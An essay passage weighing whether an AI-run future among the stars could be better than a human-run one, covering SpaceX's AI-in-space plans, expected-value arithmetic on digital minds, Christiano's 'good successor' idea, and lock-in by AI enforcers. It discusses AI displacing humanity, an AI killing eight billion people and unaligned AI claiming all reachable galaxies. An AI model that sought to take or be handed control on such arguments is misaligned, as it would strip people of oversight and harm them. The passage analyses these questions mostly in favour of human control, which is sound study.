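In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk described the merged company's mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling its shares to the public, describes the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". It presents settlement as insurance against extinction: "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs."

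The light of consciousness could be human or artificial, and SpaceX pursues both cities on other planets and AI in space. Its capital spending currently goes mainly to AI, with $7.7 billion spent on AI and $1.1 billion on its space business in the first three months of 2026. It expects to start launching AI satellites as early as 2028 and could have millions of them. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* explains that the main attraction is energy, because solar panels in the right orbit receive stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on Earth. According to The Space Review, Musk also wants an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon "shooting AI satellites into deep space".

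None of these plans involves travel to other stars, so they fall short of astronomical expansion. But they would develop much of what machine-led expansion needs, including factories beyond Earth and solar-powered computers in space.

### Counting minds on the total view

Bostrom estimates that the stars of the local supercluster could support about 10^23 biological people at a time, or about 10^38 digital minds. On the total view, a future full of AI minds would be better than one full of biological humans if each AI mind's welfare counted for more than 10^-15 of a human's, but it would be worth nothing if AI minds had no welfare.

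The 10^38 is a capacity, and an AI civilisation might use hardly any of it for minds. Let *c* be the chance that AI minds can have welfare at all, *m* the share of computing power that goes to such minds, and *w* the average welfare of each one compared with a happy human. The expected value is

10^38 × *c* × *m* × *w*.

Suppose *c* is 1%, *m* is one in a million and *w* is one in a thousand. The AI-run future is then worth 10^27 happy humans, ten thousand times as much as the biological one. But if *w* is minus one in a thousand, because the minds suffer slightly more than they enjoy themselves, the AI-run future is worth minus 10^27 happy humans. If we thought these two values of *w* equally likely, the expected value of the AI-run future would be zero.

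With numbers this large, the total view gives an extremely confident answer from premises nobody can check. We don't know whether a computer can be conscious, and we can't count on errors about this to cancel out, because the same mistake could apply to all 10^38 minds at once. A tiny change in our estimate of *w* could also turn the best possible future into the worst. We should therefore examine these premises much more carefully before basing any decision on the size of the number.

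The comparison also mixes up whether to run digital minds with who should be in control. Humans who kept control could run digital minds too, so the advantage of 10^15 comes from using computers, whoever owns them. To decide who should be in control, we should suppose that both civilisations have the same computers and ask what each would do with them. The chances below are invented.

| What happens to the stars | Value | Chance if humans keep control | Chance if AI displaces them |
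|---|---|---|---|
| Vast numbers of happy minds | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Nothing of value | 0 | 45% | 70% |
| Vast numbers of suffering minds | −1 | 5% | 10% |
| **Average value** | | **0.45** | **0.10** |

On these assumptions, human control is worth 4.5 times as much as AI control, however many minds there are. Someone who expected humans to be more cruel or careless than AI systems would value AI control more.

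### Whether AI successors would do anything valuable

An AI is unaligned if it doesn't try to do what humans want. The usual example is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. The forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that this image is a stereotype that helps explain why many people expect an unaligned AI to create almost nothing of value. Today's AI systems learn largely from human writing, so their goals may be less alien than randomly chosen goals. But a system can learn to describe human values well without caring about them.

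The post quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who doubts that we should welcome whatever our AI descendants choose to do, but also doubts that every unaligned AI would be worthless. People who welcome AI successors often think of them as our children, but Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create. An automated drinks company might spread across the galaxy pursuing some goal descended from profit, and there is no obvious reason to think this would be good.

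Christiano also separates sympathy for an AI from approval of its goals. A conscious AI could deserve kindness even if we had good reason not to give it the universe. People may soon find it hard to keep the two apart, because companies can train AI systems to evoke sympathy. Those who opposed handing over control might then look heartless, even if the systems felt nothing.

Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if giving it control would be better than a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. When pressed for a number, Christiano guessed that unaligned AI might on average recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing to align it, but added that more thought could change the estimate to zero or above 90%. At 25%, handing over control would make sense only if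 we were very likely to go extinct otherwise.

Christiano imagines a plan to show that at least some unaligned AIs could be good successors. A civilisation simulates the evolution of life until intelligent beings appear, then tests whether they would give control to others like themselves rather than risk extinction. If they pass, it gives them control of the real world. If every decent civilisation did this, each would give up its own world, and its counterparts in other simulations would receive one. They would all avoid the 10% risk of extinction, and selfish civilisations would get nothing from the exchange.

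Nobody could carry out this plan today, and it would require very accurate predictions of how simulated beings would behave with real power. It also seems to work only because the successors would share some of our values, including a sense of fairness, which weakens the example as a defence of AI that is indifferent to us. Christiano still prefers aligned AI, even to a successor that is probably good, because people who keep control can think for longer and hand it over later.

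Keeping control could create a different moral problem. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten us. For example, to keep an interstellar probe loyal for a million years, its makers might fix its goals permanently and give it no way to refuse an order. This harms nobody if the probe feels nothing, but if it is conscious, the third form of expansion in the table could require permanent servitude on billions of worlds.

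### Whether human descent matters in itself

On the total view, two galaxies with equally many people living equally good lives are equally valuable, even if the people in one descend from humans and those in the other descend from AI systems that humans built. Greaves likewise allows that it might not be a catastrophe if another intelligent and sentient species, or artificial beings, replaced humans.

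Someone who disagrees has to explain what kind of descent matters. If it is biological, digital copies of human minds may not qualify, even if they remember their childhoods on Earth. If it is cultural, AI systems that love our music and continue our science might qualify better than biological descendants who have forgotten both. Human values could also change beyond recognition in a million years even without AI. Perhaps affection and curiosity would survive, since they are much older than civilisation, but beings that could redesign their own minds might remove them.

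It also matters how much value human descent adds to a life. If it doubled a life's value, it would easily decide between two futures of similar size but would hardly affect a comparison between 10^38 minds and 10^23. Descent would matter more if the value of welfare levelled off and the value of continuing the human story did not.

Whether the expanding civilisation descends from humans is a separate issue from the harm that displacement would do to people alive at the time. An AI that killed eight billion people would wrong them even if its successors lived wonderfully, and on a person-affecting view no number of happy AI minds could make up for it. That objection would not apply if people freely chose a peaceful handover and then lived out good lives. Human descent may also be evidence about a civilisation's values, because a civilisation run by humans has some reason to care about what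 humans care about. We would not need that evidence if we could examine the values directly.

### How the four limits change the comparison

The limit on physical resources is a reason to delay, because a civilisation can gain far more by travelling faster than by leaving early. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes at 99% of the speed of light reach about 36 times as many galaxies as probes at 50%. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years to develop the faster probes would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. The wait could also give people time to learn whether machines are conscious. Machines are physically better suited to the journey than humans, but this does not settle who should control them.

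Continuing extinction risk is the best reason for speed. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next century but only an 11% chance of surviving the next thousand years. If machines could leave in a hundred years and people only in a thousand, machines would be about seven times as likely to get away. Leaving early helps only if the danger cannot follow them. If most of the risk came from AI, a hurried launch of AI probes could spread it.

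An AI-run civilisation might also last longer, since it could keep copies of itself in many places. With a constant risk of 1% per century, a human-run future is worth 99 times as much as one of its centuries. If AI systems reduced the risk to 0.01%, an AI-run future would be worth 9,999 times as much as one of its centuries. It would then be better overall even if each of its centuries were only slightly more than 1% as good as a century of the human-run future. But humans might achieve the same safety by using AI systems without giving up control, unless humans themselves were the main source of danger.

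If value levels off at about the scale of one happy solar system, gambling on AI is much harder to justify. In the earlier tanh example, a happy solar system under human control is worth 0.76. Suppose handing control to AI gives a 50% chance of happy minds around every reachable star and a 50% chance of nothing. This gamble is worth 0.5, so keeping control and staying at home is better. On the total view, the same gamble would be worth 5 × 10^21 solar-system utopias.

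However, if value levels off, it is also easier for an AI successor to be good enough. If an AI gave happy minds one part in 10^20 of the reachable star systems, they would still have about a hundred solar-system utopias, with nearly the maximum value. An AI that cared only slightly about welfare might do this, and the outcome would be good enough as long as the AI did nothing bad with the rest. If badness has no limit, even a small chance that it would fill the other systems with suffering is a decisive reason to oppose its expansion.

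Rival civilisations make using galaxies well more important relative to reaching them, because they could make up for galaxies we never settled but not for those we used badly. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of expanding, and each galaxy it settled would be worth 50 units. One programme raises the chance to 60%, and another raises the value of each settled galaxy to 55. The table shows what each programme adds per galaxy on the total view, first with no rivals and then with aliens who would settle 84% of the galaxies if we didn't, and use them just as well as we would.

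| Programme | No rivals | With rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance of expanding from 50% to 60% | 5 | 0.8 |
| Raise the value of a settled galaxy from 50 to 55 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An AI that expands and keeps other civilisations out can therefore be worse than human extinction. Christiano guesses that an unaligned AI that took all our galaxies would lose 75% of their value. If humanity died out instead, and aliens as good as us recovered 64% of the galaxies, only 36% of the value would be lost. If there were no aliens to recover them, extinction would lose all of it, and the AI would be the better outcome.

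Rival civilisations give us a strong reason to keep control of what our probes do, but a very weak reason to launch them quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg note that early civilisations could claim far more than late ones, but Hanson and colleagues expect our first meeting with another civilisation to be at least 200 million years from now. If our neighbours spread at the same speed as us, leaving a million years later would reduce the volume we could claim by less than 1%.

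### How the first claims could become permanent

Control matters more if early decisions about AI and space are hard to reverse. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this "lock-in" and says it is at least as likely this century as extinction.

Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work that humans can, could enforce a constitution without having to win over each new generation of officials and soldiers, as a human government must. The AI could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the originals to check that its goals had not changed. A dictator would not need this technology from the start. One who held power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and might obtain the AI during those twenty.

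The other way is through the first division of the stars. A group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. Defenders would have the advantages Ćirković describes, would be hard to target across light years, and could fill the attackers' path with dust. Whoever first claimed a system might then control it permanently and preserve their values there.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would make the first launch even more important. Probes would go straight to distant galaxies and spread from there, so two or three generations of replicators could reach every star. That would leave few chances for values to drift, unlike in the common picture of expansion, where each colony founds the next in a long series of short hops and gradually changes along the way. A single decision-maker could therefore set the instructions for all the probes.

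Forethought concludes that the division of resources matters even if nobody goes extinct. In an invented example, civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving. If it survives, groups that would use the stars well get 30% of them, and the other groups create nothing of value. Raising the chance of survival to 81% adds 0.3% of the best possible value. Raising the good groups' share to 31% adds 0.8%, even though it doesn't prevent a catastrophe.

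The contest for the solar system could come much sooner. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks that whoever starts the first swarm of solar collectors will probably gain a decisive advantage, unless AI has already given someone one, and that this may be only 10 to 35 years away. This might happen at Mercury, where, on the figures given, the machines dismantle most of the planet in the last four years, so a rival who started five years behind could find little of it left.

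In a podcast episode summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then keep rivals out of space. SpaceX says in its prospectus that Musk will control the outcome of shareholder votes. One country, and one person within it, could therefore hold much of the early power over space.

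A lead in rockets falls far short of permanent control. Rivals could jam or hack satellites, attack them with lasers from the ground, or strike launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to dominate space but refrain from using it. Permanent rule by AI would also require an enforcer whose goals stayed exactly as intended for as long as civilisation lasted. If engineers got those goals wrong, any backups would preserve the mistake.

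These doubts make lock-in less certain, but we still have a reason to act before the first claims. Forethought suggests developing general AI through a project shared by several countries, because even a democracy might become autocratic once its economy and army no longer needed human labour. It acknowledges that some such measures could make an arms race worse, depending on how governments carried them out.
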